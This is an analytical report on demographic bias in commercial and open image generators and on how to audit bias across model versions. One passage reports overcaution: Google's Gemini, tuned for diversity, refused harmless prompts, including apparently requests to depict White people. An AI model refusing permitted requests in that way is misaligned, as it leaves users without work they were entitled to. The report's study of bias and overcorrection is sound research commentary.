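For chief executives, the correction increased age bias but greatly reduced racial bias. Elderly people went from 55.8% of the images to 0.5%, and young people from 1.3% to 87.5%. White people's share fell from 94% to 52.8%, although nobody asked for a change in race. Nurses went from 99.5% women to 87% men because the method steers away from one group with no target at which to stop. The nurses were also older and more often Black after the correction.

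Some of these side effects may come from the wording of the descriptions, which included "young female" for nurses and "white hair" for chief executives. The description for firefighters listed only racial features, yet their typical age changed from young to middle-aged, which is better evidence that the model itself links race and age. The age figures are rough, though, because the two annotators agreed on the age of only half of the chief executives in the uncorrected images.

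### Balanced totals, missing people

A correction can balance gender and race separately and still leave out a combination of the two. Suppose a corrected model produces these 100 pictures of doctors:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| White | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If half of a model's images show Black men and half show White women, the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from equal shares is 0 for gender and 0 for race. Across the four combinations of gender and race, the MAD is 0.25, two thirds of its maximum. With more than two racial groups, Black women could be the only combination missing, and testing gender and race separately would still not detect it.

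*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* tests for bias across combinations of gender and race. The researchers trained a small addition to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 until classifiers found the desired mix of faces, then tested it on 50 occupations not used in training. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares of the faces, averaged over every pair of groups. When all the faces belong to one group, the score is 1 for two genders, 0.5 for four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations.

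| Correction | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Correcting gender alone left the combined score almost unchanged. Correcting race alone raised the gender score from 0.67 to 0.74, meaning the more common gender went from about 84% of the faces to 87%. That increase is small compared with the differences between occupations, so it could be due to chance. Correcting both together gave the lowest score in every column.

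The direction of the side effect also depended on the method. When the team added a sentence to the prompt asking for gender diversity, the race score fell from 0.42 to 0.37. An older technique for removing gender bias, debiasVL, raised the gender score to 0.98.

These results have two limitations. One racial category combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so a stereotype could shift between those groups without changing the score. Also, when the researchers adjusted the image network instead of the text encoder, the model learned to produce some faces that looked like one gender but that the classifier labelled as the other. A lower score can therefore come partly from misclassified faces.

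Separate corrections can also work together. *LightFair* loaded its gender and race corrections together into versions 1.5 and 2.1 and reported good results for six combinations of gender and race, without training on those combinations.

### Predicting the side effects

In *BiasConnect*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether correcting bias in one trait would reduce or worsen bias in others. They used 26 occupations and eight traits: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, emotion, clothing and setting. For example, they simulated an ethnicity correction for athletes by requesting equal numbers of White, African American, Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic athletes. A visual question-answering model then labelled the other traits in the pictures.

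The score for the effect of correcting trait x on trait y is

IS = (bias in y before) − (bias in y after)

where bias is the distance from equal shares. A positive score means that correcting x also improved y, and a negative one means that it made y worse.

For athletes, a more even ethnic mix came with fewer women, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. The score was −0.198, which for a trait with two groups means the split moved about 20 percentage points further from even. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of librarians, those dressed formally looked serious and those dressed informally looked happy, so varying the clothes also varied the emotions, with a score of +0.115. For salespeople, asking for more ethnic variety varied the clothing more than asking for varied clothing did.

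Shukla and colleagues also ran real corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one trait at a time, using an existing method called ITI-GEN. Another trait became less even in 29.4% of cases and improved or stayed the same in the rest. The 29.4% counts any decline, however small, and the main tests used only 48 images per prompt, so some of the declines are probably noise.

*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), a follow-up paper by the same team, compared the predictions with the results of real corrections. The correlation averaged 0.65, so the predictions account for roughly 40% of the variation in the results. They are useful for choosing what to check but can't replace testing after a correction.

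The follow-up also introduced InterMit, a program that repeatedly corrects whichever trait is expected to bring the largest overall improvement. Users choose the traits and how much each one matters. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average remaining bias was 0.33 with InterMit and 0.52 with ITI-GEN, on a scale from 0 to 1. InterMit also needed fewer corrections per prompt, 2.38 compared with 3.15. The comparison favours InterMit somewhat, because ITI-GEN was not designed for more than three traits and the two programs change the images in different ways.

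InterMit stops when the average bias falls below 0.35, which can leave one trait uncorrected. For lawyers, the researchers gave emotion and gender equal weight. The program corrected emotion, which brought the average to 0.33, and stopped without correcting gender. If emotion had become perfectly even, gender could still have had a bias of 0.66.

### New stereotypes in the background

Counting faces misses changes elsewhere in the picture. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the "face of successful man with his house" and applied existing methods for racial diversity. The men became more diverse, but the correction introduced another stereotype by showing some racial groups with run-down houses. Wu and colleagues saw a similar link between African men and run-down houses when they repeated an earlier team's test.

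Park and colleagues' own method picks a group at random for each image, with equal probability, and changes only the parts that show the person. It learns where those parts are from outlines of the people in its training images. They tested it on 36 occupations with 160 images each and scored bias from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1, when only one group appears.

| Race correction on version 1.5 | Bias score | Similarity to the original picture |
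|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Among the older methods, the one that reduced bias more also changed the pictures more. The new method did better on both measures, so this trade-off is not inevitable. However, keeping pictures close to the originals also keeps any stereotypes in their backgrounds, for example if a model always puts cleaners in shabby rooms.

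Another side effect appeared when *DebiasPI* (2025) gave DALL·E 3 a list of races, or of gender and race combinations, to depict. In 93 of 200 cases, the image had two panels, one showing a person before career success and the other after it. In some, the second panel showed a different person. Skin tone differed between the panels in 14 images, and it went from darker to lighter in all of them. If the direction were random, all 14 would go that way about once in 16,000 times.

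Many of these methods build on *Fair Diffusion* (2023), an early way to correct a trained model without retraining it. A developer registers a concept and its bias, such as "nurse" and gender, and the program steers each picture towards a chosen group. Park and colleagues point out that it does nothing for unregistered concepts. Newer methods such as theirs and *LightFair* do not need a list of occupations. Most tests still use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, but *FairFlow* (2026) addresses diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

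### Words added to the prompt

OpenAI tried to correct bias in DALL·E 2 by changing users' prompts. It had already reweighted the training data to undo the effects of its filter, but that left the original bias in place. On 18 July 2022 it announced a "system level" technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, did not explain how the technique worked.

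Within hours, users found evidence that DALL·E 2 was adding demographic words to their prompts. Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells* that Andy Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The system had apparently added those words to the end of his prompt, and the image model had drawn them on the signs. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK".

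An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). The world's population is another choice of reference distribution, and it doesn't match every occupation, since women are about half of the world's people but far fewer than half of its firefighters.

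Offert and Phan argue that adding words to users' prompts "did not fix the model but the user". The image model kept its associations, which could still appear in anything the added words did not cover, such as age, clothing or surroundings. The added words also make versions harder to compare, because a test of the product measures their effect and the image model's together.

DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts into longer ones. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, requested 50 images for each of 30 professions or activities from DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Cascade and Meta's Emu. DALL·E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the 30. Women made up 78% of its chief executives and 82% of its surgeons. In Stable Diffusion XL's images, 100% of chief executives and 98% of surgeons were men.

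The responses showed that DALL·E 3 had revised every prompt. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic, and a request to leave the prompt alone produced a Middle Eastern man in his forties. Hammad and Sowah suggest that these revisions explain the female majorities. This is plausible, but they could not run the model without the revisions.

Whether this counts as overcorrection depends on the reference. With equal shares as the reference, DALL·E 3's chief executives have a gender MAD of 0.28, compared with 0.5 for XL, so the bias is smaller but favours the other gender. With workforce figures as the reference, the result can be much worse. Hammad and Sowah report that 73% of DALL·E 3's pilots were women, compared with 5.8% of real airline pilots. (The figure of 73% is impossible with 50 images, so the sample sizes must have varied.)

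Other tests of DALL·E 3 found a male majority. In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024), women made up 14% of the DALL·E 3 images with a clear gender, compared with 1% for XL. The prompts differed, and OpenAI may have changed how it rewrites them between tests, so the female majorities may not be a fixed property of DALL·E 3.

Rewriting prompts can also add stereotypes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined DALL·E 3's revised prompts for people from different countries doing everyday activities. For cooking, 88% of the revised prompts contained the word "traditional".

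### Gemini's false historical pictures

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini app the ability to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of White people. Google paused the feature on Thursday 22 February (date inferred from Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*).

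The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature, which used its Imagen 2 model, to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model became so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

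The first fault explains the images of soldiers, and the second explains the refusals. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both, so Gemini's failure is not clear evidence against prompt rewriting in particular.

### Were the corrections just too crude?

Defenders of bias correction can reply that Gemini applied one rule to every prompt and that a more careful system would have avoided the problem. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide the best test of this argument in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They assembled 756 cases of groups in historical events, took the participants' race or gender from Wikipedia, and asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict the groups.

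They then added a general instruction to show diverse people. Alternatively, they had a language model look up who took part in the event and include that information in the prompt. The table shows how often DALL·E 3 correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups, for two wordings of the diversity instruction.

| Prompt | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 64.9% |
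| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Diversity instruction with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The general instruction reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and adding the retrieved facts raised it by more than that. The first row may already include some correction, because DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts by default. The results support the reply for historical prompts, but every test case was historical, so they do not show whether the same system would still produce a varied set of people for "a doctor".

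A system still has to decide which prompts call for accuracy. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) proves a trade-off between factual accuracy and fairness. For example, if a historical group was all male, showing it with more equal shares of men and women makes the images less accurate. A system can avoid the conflict for "a doctor" by treating it differently from "a pope", but it can misclassify prompts. *FairImagen* (2025) found that its own method and a rival one added women to historically male roles. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) offers a benchmark that penalises both too much diversity and too little.

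Better rewriting also reduces bias with ordinary prompts. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) had four language models rewrite job prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, with four images per prompt. With the original prompts, 12 of the 14 jobs showed only one gender. After Claude rewrote the prompts, every job included the gender that had been underrepresented. That gender was missing from one job with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama. The share of people of colour rose from 25.4% to about 55% with most of the rewriters. The more successful prompts described specific, visible features, while the weaker ones often just included the word "diverse".

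The reply is less convincing for side effects on other traits. Kupssinskü and colleagues wrote a separate correction for each occupation, and the *BiasConnect* simulations gave each group exactly equal numbers, yet other traits still changed. Correcting traits together reduces this problem, but only for the traits on the developer's list, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added trait. The categories that Shukla and colleagues used for their eight traits produce 6,912 combinations, so generating one image of each would take 144 times the 48 images they generated per prompt.

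## Have commercial image generators become less biased with each release?

OpenAI's published figures cover only one change of version. In 2025, its new image generator showed a wider range of people than DALL·E 3, but most were still White and male, and East Asian people appeared less often. Its safety reports on two later versions, Images 2.0 and 2.5, don't measure who appears in the pictures. Outsiders can't measure the earlier changes themselves because OpenAI has withdrawn DALL·E 2 and 3.

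### A product instead of a model

A test of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT measured the combined result of a language model that rewrote the request, an image model that drew it, and filters that could block the request or the picture. OpenAI could change any of these without changing the product's name, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 is one fixed set of files.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the system's risks and tests, the people in early testers' pictures were mostly White, young and female. Just before the launch, OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT to write more varied descriptions of people into the prompts.

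OpenAI also writes that the ChatGPT and developer versions sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. Two audits of "DALL·E 3" may therefore have tested different systems, which could help explain why outside studies disagree about whether it draws mostly men or mostly women.

Filters could also change the mix of people shown, for example by blocking more pictures of women than of men. The effect is probably small for ordinary requests. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3's successor on realistic requests, the system allowed 99.3% of those that complied with its rules.

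More recent versions add further steps, such as the "thinking" mode in Images 2.0 (April 2026), which can search the web and reason about a request before drawing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) describes the image model as a capability within a larger platform rather than a standalone product. OpenAI also wants pictures for vague prompts to depend eventually on the user's location. If it does that, the same prompt will produce a different demographic mix in each place, and an audit from one country won't apply to another.

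### Is it still a diffusion model?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and DALL·E 3's successor, 4o image generation, as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the request and the pieces before it.

OpenAI's image generators may still use diffusion. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) includes a sample picture of a whiteboard, and its prompt specifies a diagram that runs from tokens (small units of data) through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels. This suggests a hybrid, in which a transformer lays out the picture and a diffusion model renders the details. But the diagram is part of a demonstration, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a description of the product. The reports on Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't describe the architecture.

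Explanations for bias in Stable Diffusion, such as a biased text encoder or the number of sampling steps, may not apply to commercial image generators. Researchers can still compare who appears in the pictures, since that requires only the same prompts and labels.

### DALL·E 3 was not measured against DALL·E 2

OpenAI's 2023 report on DALL·E 3 has no figures comparing the model's demographic bias with DALL·E 2's. OpenAI writes only that the new model's default pictures over-represented people who look White, female and young, and that these biases resembled those of DALL·E 2.

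It did chart the people in early testers' pictures, but the testers had written their own prompts. If many of them asked for pictures of women, the chart would show many women, whatever the model did by default.

OpenAI's main bias test scored the rewritten prompts, not the pictures. It measured whether ChatGPT added details of gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and how those details were distributed. OpenAI cautions that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

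| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriting step | Second step by GPT-4 | Second step by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the product with the tuned instructions but without the second step, as a trade-off between performance, speed and convenience for users. This setup scored 3.2 points higher than the original instructions, compared with a gain of 16.3 points for the best combination.

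OpenAI also changed the training data. Its filter for DALL·E 2 had removed more images of women than of men, so for DALL·E 3 it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material. OpenAI says this reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no measurement of the effect.

### 4o image generation compared with DALL·E 3

In March 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of demographic bias between versions of its image generators, which it had not done in 2023. It gave DALL·E 3 and 4o image generation the same kinds of prompts, some for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and some for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and automatically labelled gender, race and skin tone in the images.

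OpenAI reports the share of each group and two measures of variety. One is the percentage of prompts that produced more than one gender, race or skin tone in 20 attempts. The other is entropy, which Luccioni and colleagues also used. OpenAI divides it by its maximum, so 0 means everyone belongs to one group and 1 means all groups have equal shares.

| Measure | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
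|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

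OpenAI concludes that 4o image generation is less biased on all its metrics, and entropy scores and image variety improved in every test. OpenAI acknowledges that the people in the images are still mostly male and light-skinned.

The racial shares show both a reduction in bias and a smaller shift. Across all the pictures of individuals, the race MAD over OpenAI's seven groups fell from 0.216 to 0.164, out of a maximum of 0.245. The total variation distance between the two systems is 0.28, with White people losing 23 percentage points, East Asian people losing 5, and Black people gaining 19. East Asian people lost more than two thirds of their already small share in pictures of both individuals and groups. Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin each made up 0% in both systems.

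Gender balance improved less than racial balance, and 4o's overall split of 79% to 21% makes the pictures for individual prompts look more mixed than they were. If r is the share of the less common gender for a prompt, the entropy for that prompt is at least 2r, so 4o's average entropy of 0.27 means that r averaged at most 13.5%. The gender MAD, averaged over prompts, is therefore at least 0.365 for 4o and, by the same calculation, at least 0.415 for DALL·E 3. The pooled shares would give only 0.29 and 0.36.

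Some of the prompts for individuals must also have produced mostly women, because otherwise women's overall share could not exceed 13.5%. OpenAI doesn't publish results for each prompt, so readers can't tell which prompts these were, or whether the images for any job switched from mostly one gender to mostly the other between the two systems.

The percentage of prompts with more than one gender is a lenient measure, since one woman among 20 people is enough to pass. A prompt that produces women in only 5% of pictures would pass 64% of the time. Even so, 4o image generation showed a single gender for 54% of the prompts for individuals. The near-perfect results for groups are less impressive because each of those pictures shows several people, which makes it easier to include more than one gender.

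OpenAI also tested for the opposite fault, which is varying the people in a picture when the prompt implies a particular group, as "the founding fathers" does. The pictures matched expectations 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for 4o image generation. The newer system was more varied on open prompts and more accurate on historical ones. Its greater variety did not bring more of the errors that led Google to pause Gemini's pictures of people in 2024.

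OpenAI ran this test on its own product. It doesn't state how many prompts it used, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The gender shares for DALL·E 3's groups add up to 96%, although OpenAI says it adjusted all the figures to total 100%. Because the whole system changed, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the new architecture, the training data or the later tuning.

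The figures for DALL·E 3 also seem to contradict OpenAI's earlier description of it. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the model's default pictures leaned female, but in 2025 it found 86% men among individuals. Different prompts could explain this, because the early testers asked for whatever they liked. A change to ChatGPT's instructions in the meantime could also explain it. The 2025 test seems to have gone through ChatGPT, since OpenAI mentions requests for which ChatGPT never called DALL·E 3. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, the 2024 study that found 14% women, gives the later figure some outside support.

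### No figures for Images 2.0 and 2.5

In the 2025 report, OpenAI called its two measures of variety "key metrics for measuring progress toward a more representative model". Neither appears in its reports on Images 2.0 and 2.5. OpenAI may still track them internally, but the last results it published are for 4o image generation.

| Version | Date of report | Test of who appears | Earlier version used for comparison |
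|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 3 October 2023 | Scores for rewritten prompts, and a chart of early testers' pictures | None |
| 4o image generation | 25 March 2025 | Gender, race and skin tone, 20 runs per prompt | DALL·E 3 |
| Images 2.0 | 21 April 2026 | None | None |
| Images 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | None | Images 2.0, for unsafe pictures only |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers prompts written to provoke images that break OpenAI's rules, such as violent or sexual images. After filtering, 99.1% of the results were safe in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode.

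OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) compares the two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. Unsafe pictures got past the filters in 1.09% of cases for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The comparison covers unsafe content rather than demographic bias, but OpenAI could run its 2025 prompts on both versions in the same way.

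The rate in the safety test's hate category was 0.36% for all three models. That category covers deliberate requests for hateful pictures, so a model that draws every surgeon as a man could still pass.

The period without bias figures also includes GPT-Image-1.5, an intermediate upgrade from December 2025. Gupta and Brown's small exploratory test found that GPT-image-1 generated mostly men, but it covered neither that upgrade nor Images 2.0. OpenAI's images reach far more people than those from most models in academic audits. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

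### An outside test of Gemini

Outside researchers have tested newer commercial systems, but a test of one version can't show whether it improved on the last. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with three open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the more compact BK-SDM Base and Koala Lightning.

They generated about 100 images per prompt with each open model but only 15 with Gemini, which made 75 Gemini images in total. Three of the five prompts concerned people: a magazine cover with the most beautiful person in the world, a doctor performing surgery, and people celebrating a festival in India. The other two, about an animal and an insect, served as a check. A language model captioned the images, and a program searched the captions for words that indicate gender, ethnicity or skin tone.

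On the magazine covers, 74% of the people generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were White, while Gemini's were spread across four ethnic groups. Among the surgeons, 91% of Koala's were men and all 15 of Gemini's were women. That sample is small, but an all-female result would be unlikely if women made up less than about 82% of the surgeons Gemini generates. Gemini seems to have replaced the usual male surgeons with equally uniform female ones, much as DALL·E 3 did in Hammad and Sowah's test.

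Jaiswal and colleagues report that ethnic skew on the magazine covers was twelve times greater in Stable Diffusion 1.5 than in Gemini. They measured it with KL divergence, another way to express the distance from equal shares:

KL = Σ pᵢ · log(k · pᵢ)

where k is the number of groups. The scores were 0.765 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.063 for Gemini. These values fit the other published results only if k counts just the groups that appeared, which were five for Stable Diffusion and four for Gemini. A model that never shows a group then pays no penalty for leaving it out. With all six of the study's ethnic groups as the reference for both models, the scores would be about 0.95 and 0.47, so the skew would be about twice as great, not twelve times.

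The same problem produces a perfect score for Gemini's surgeons. The study's "bias amplification" is

BA = Σ |pᵢ − 1/k|

If only women appear, k is 1 and the result is 0.00, which Jaiswal and colleagues take as confirmation that Gemini did not reinforce a stereotype. If k counted all three possible labels (male, female and unknown), the result would be 1.33, the maximum. The measure also has little to do with what most researchers call amplification, since it is the MAD multiplied by the number of groups and involves no training data.

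The study's overall ranking is no more reliable. On its combined scale, where lower means less biased, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages 0.37 and Gemini 0.47. Much of the older model's advantage comes from a score of 0.06 for surgeons. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that surgical masks and gowns hid the person's gender in 42% of those pictures. The average also includes the animal and insect prompts.

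Jaiswal and colleagues credit training on human feedback for Gemini's more even ethnic mix. But Gemini also differs from the open models in developer, size and training data, so the comparison can't separate these causes. Because they tested no earlier version of Gemini, their results don't show whether Google's updates made it less biased.

### Old versions disappear

On 14 November 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* later confirmed the removal and reported that the remaining DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT would close on 30 August.

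Outsiders can no longer check OpenAI's figures for DALL·E 3. They can relabel saved pictures, but they can't try a new prompt or generate a larger sample. Anyone who has the files can still run Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in the same year as DALL·E 2.

OpenAI is also retiring its newer image models quickly. It plans to shut down GPT-Image-1.5 on 1 December 2026, less than a year after its release, and GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after its release. It promises at least three months' notice for image models, compared with six for most of its other models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

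Gupta and Brown published their comparison of Stable Diffusion versions in 2026 and could still include one from 2022. Researchers comparing OpenAI's products have to test the old version while OpenAI still sells it. GPT-Image-2 and its replacement, GPT-Image-2.6, are both available from 4 November 2026 to 10 February 2027. That gives researchers a little over three months to run the same prompts on both, which is less time than an academic study usually takes.

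## How should a new version be compared with the last one?

Auditors should give the old and new versions the same prompts, generate enough pictures to rule out chance, and check the labelling software on each version's output. An audit of only one version can show that it is biased, but not whether an update reduced the bias.

The best-known precedent comes from software that labels faces. In May 2017, *Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a set of photographs roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three companies then released new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors, had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the lowest and highest error rates fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points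 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%. Nobody had run the test on their earlier versions, so these figures could be an improvement or a decline. Without those earlier results, the retest also can't prove that the first audit caused the other three companies to improve.

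Both versions also have to be scored by the same rules. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence.

To retest an image generator, auditors have to compare each demographic group's share across many pictures, because a prompt for "a cook" has no single correct picture. Face classifiers are easier to retest because every photograph has a correct label.

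### The steps of a version-by-version audit

A version-by-version audit applies the same bias test to each release. Six steps make the results comparable:

1. Archive the exact models, including the files, the software and the settings. A name is not enough, since Vice and colleagues got different scores from two uploads of version 1.5. For a model that a company offers only online, auditors can archive just the pictures, so they need a large sample before the company retires it.
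2. Fix the prompts and phrasings before looking at the new version's pictures. Otherwise the choice of prompts may favour one version, even unintentionally.
3. Add new prompts without dropping old ones, and run the new prompts on the old version as well.
4. Run each model at its native settings, then run all of them at matched settings.
5. Report every group's share for each prompt, with the number of usable and discarded pictures.
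6. Measure the amount of bias in each version and the shift between versions separately.

The comparison needs several phrasings of each prompt because small changes in wording can affect the results. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, gave Stable Diffusion four prompts with nearly the same meaning ("a person", "one person", "an individual" and "a human being") and found markedly different gender splits. Gupta and Brown recommend at least three to five phrasings per occupation.

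Adding prompts between audits can distort the average. Suppose a model has a MAD of 0.40 over ten occupations. The next version scores the same on those ten, but the auditor adds five occupations with a MAD of 0.10. The overall average falls to 0.30, although the model has not improved. Comparing the two versions on the original ten avoids this, and running the five new occupations on the archived older version gives them a baseline too.

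Running each version at its native settings shows what people get from that release. Running the versions again with the same picture size, number of sampling steps and guidance weight shows whether a difference persists. No single picture size suits every Stable Diffusion version, so these matched runs should cover both 512 and 1024 pixels.

A summary score can hide the result that matters. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, tested XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image on 92 occupations, with no stated surroundings, with fitting surroundings and with unrelated ones. They scored how consistently a trait appears as

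score = share / (1 + range)

where the share is a percentage and the range is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest shares in the three conditions. For female dancers, three of the models scored 100 and FLUX.1 scored 19.7. FLUX.1 would get that score if women made up 19.7% of its dancers in every condition, but also if they made up 98.5% with a range of 4 points. The score alone can't distinguish a model that draws mostly male dancers from one that draws almost only women. The shares would.

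The report should also include discarded pictures. The male share that Wu and colleagues give for "cook" in version 2.1 implies 33 men among 46 usable faces. Labeling the other four pictures could have put the share anywhere from 66% to 74%.

Samples from two versions will show some total variation distance by chance alone. If two identical models each drew six racial groups in equal shares, two samples of 50 pictures would differ by about 0.18 on average, and two samples of 400 by about 0.06. Auditors can estimate this chance distance for any prompt by running the old version twice with different random noise. A distance between the old and new versions suggests a real change only if it is clearly larger than the distance between those two runs.

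Chance raises MAD as well, especially in small samples, so it is best to compare equal numbers of usable pictures.

### How many pictures are enough?

Most published comparisons use too few pictures per prompt to detect anything but large changes. The share of men among Wu and colleagues' cooks rose from 55.1% in version 1.5 to 71.7% in 2.1, or from 27 of 49 usable faces to 33 of 46. The standard error of the difference between two shares is

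SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which here comes to 9.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about −2 to +36 points. The 16.6-point rise could be real, but the data are also compatible with no change at all. Only the further rise to 100% in XL puts the trend beyond doubt.

Auditors can calculate the necessary number of pictures in advance. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general formula. When people label every picture, it reduces to

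n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each version. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the audit would detect a real change of the chosen size four times in five.

| Real change in a group's share | Pictures per prompt and version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 |
| 90% to 95% | 432 |

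With 50 pictures per version, the chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% is only about 17%. With 100, as in Gupta and Brown's study, it is about 30%. A finding of "no significant change" from samples this small is weak evidence that the bias stayed the same.

Comparing the two versions' margins of error can also mislead. Gupta and Brown give a margin of up to 9.8 points for each occupation's share. The margin for the difference between two such shares is larger, up to 13.9 points, because both shares contain sampling error.

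Averaging over many prompts gives a smaller margin of error, 1.8 points for each version as a whole in Gupta and Brown's study. But that margin covers only the 20 occupations they chose. To generalise to other jobs, an auditor has to allow for how much the change varies between occupations. Suppose men's share rises by 4 points on average, about as much as from version 1.5 to XL, and the changes have a standard deviation of 12 points across occupations (an invented figure). The standard error is then 12/√20, or 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10. The auditor could narrow it by adding occupations, but more pictures of the same 20 would barely help.

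### Many prompts, many false alarms

An audit that compares two versions on 20 prompts runs 20 tests, one for each prompt. If the update changed nothing and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the audit will produce one false alarm on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing every pair among four versions takes 120 tests and produces an average of six false alarms.

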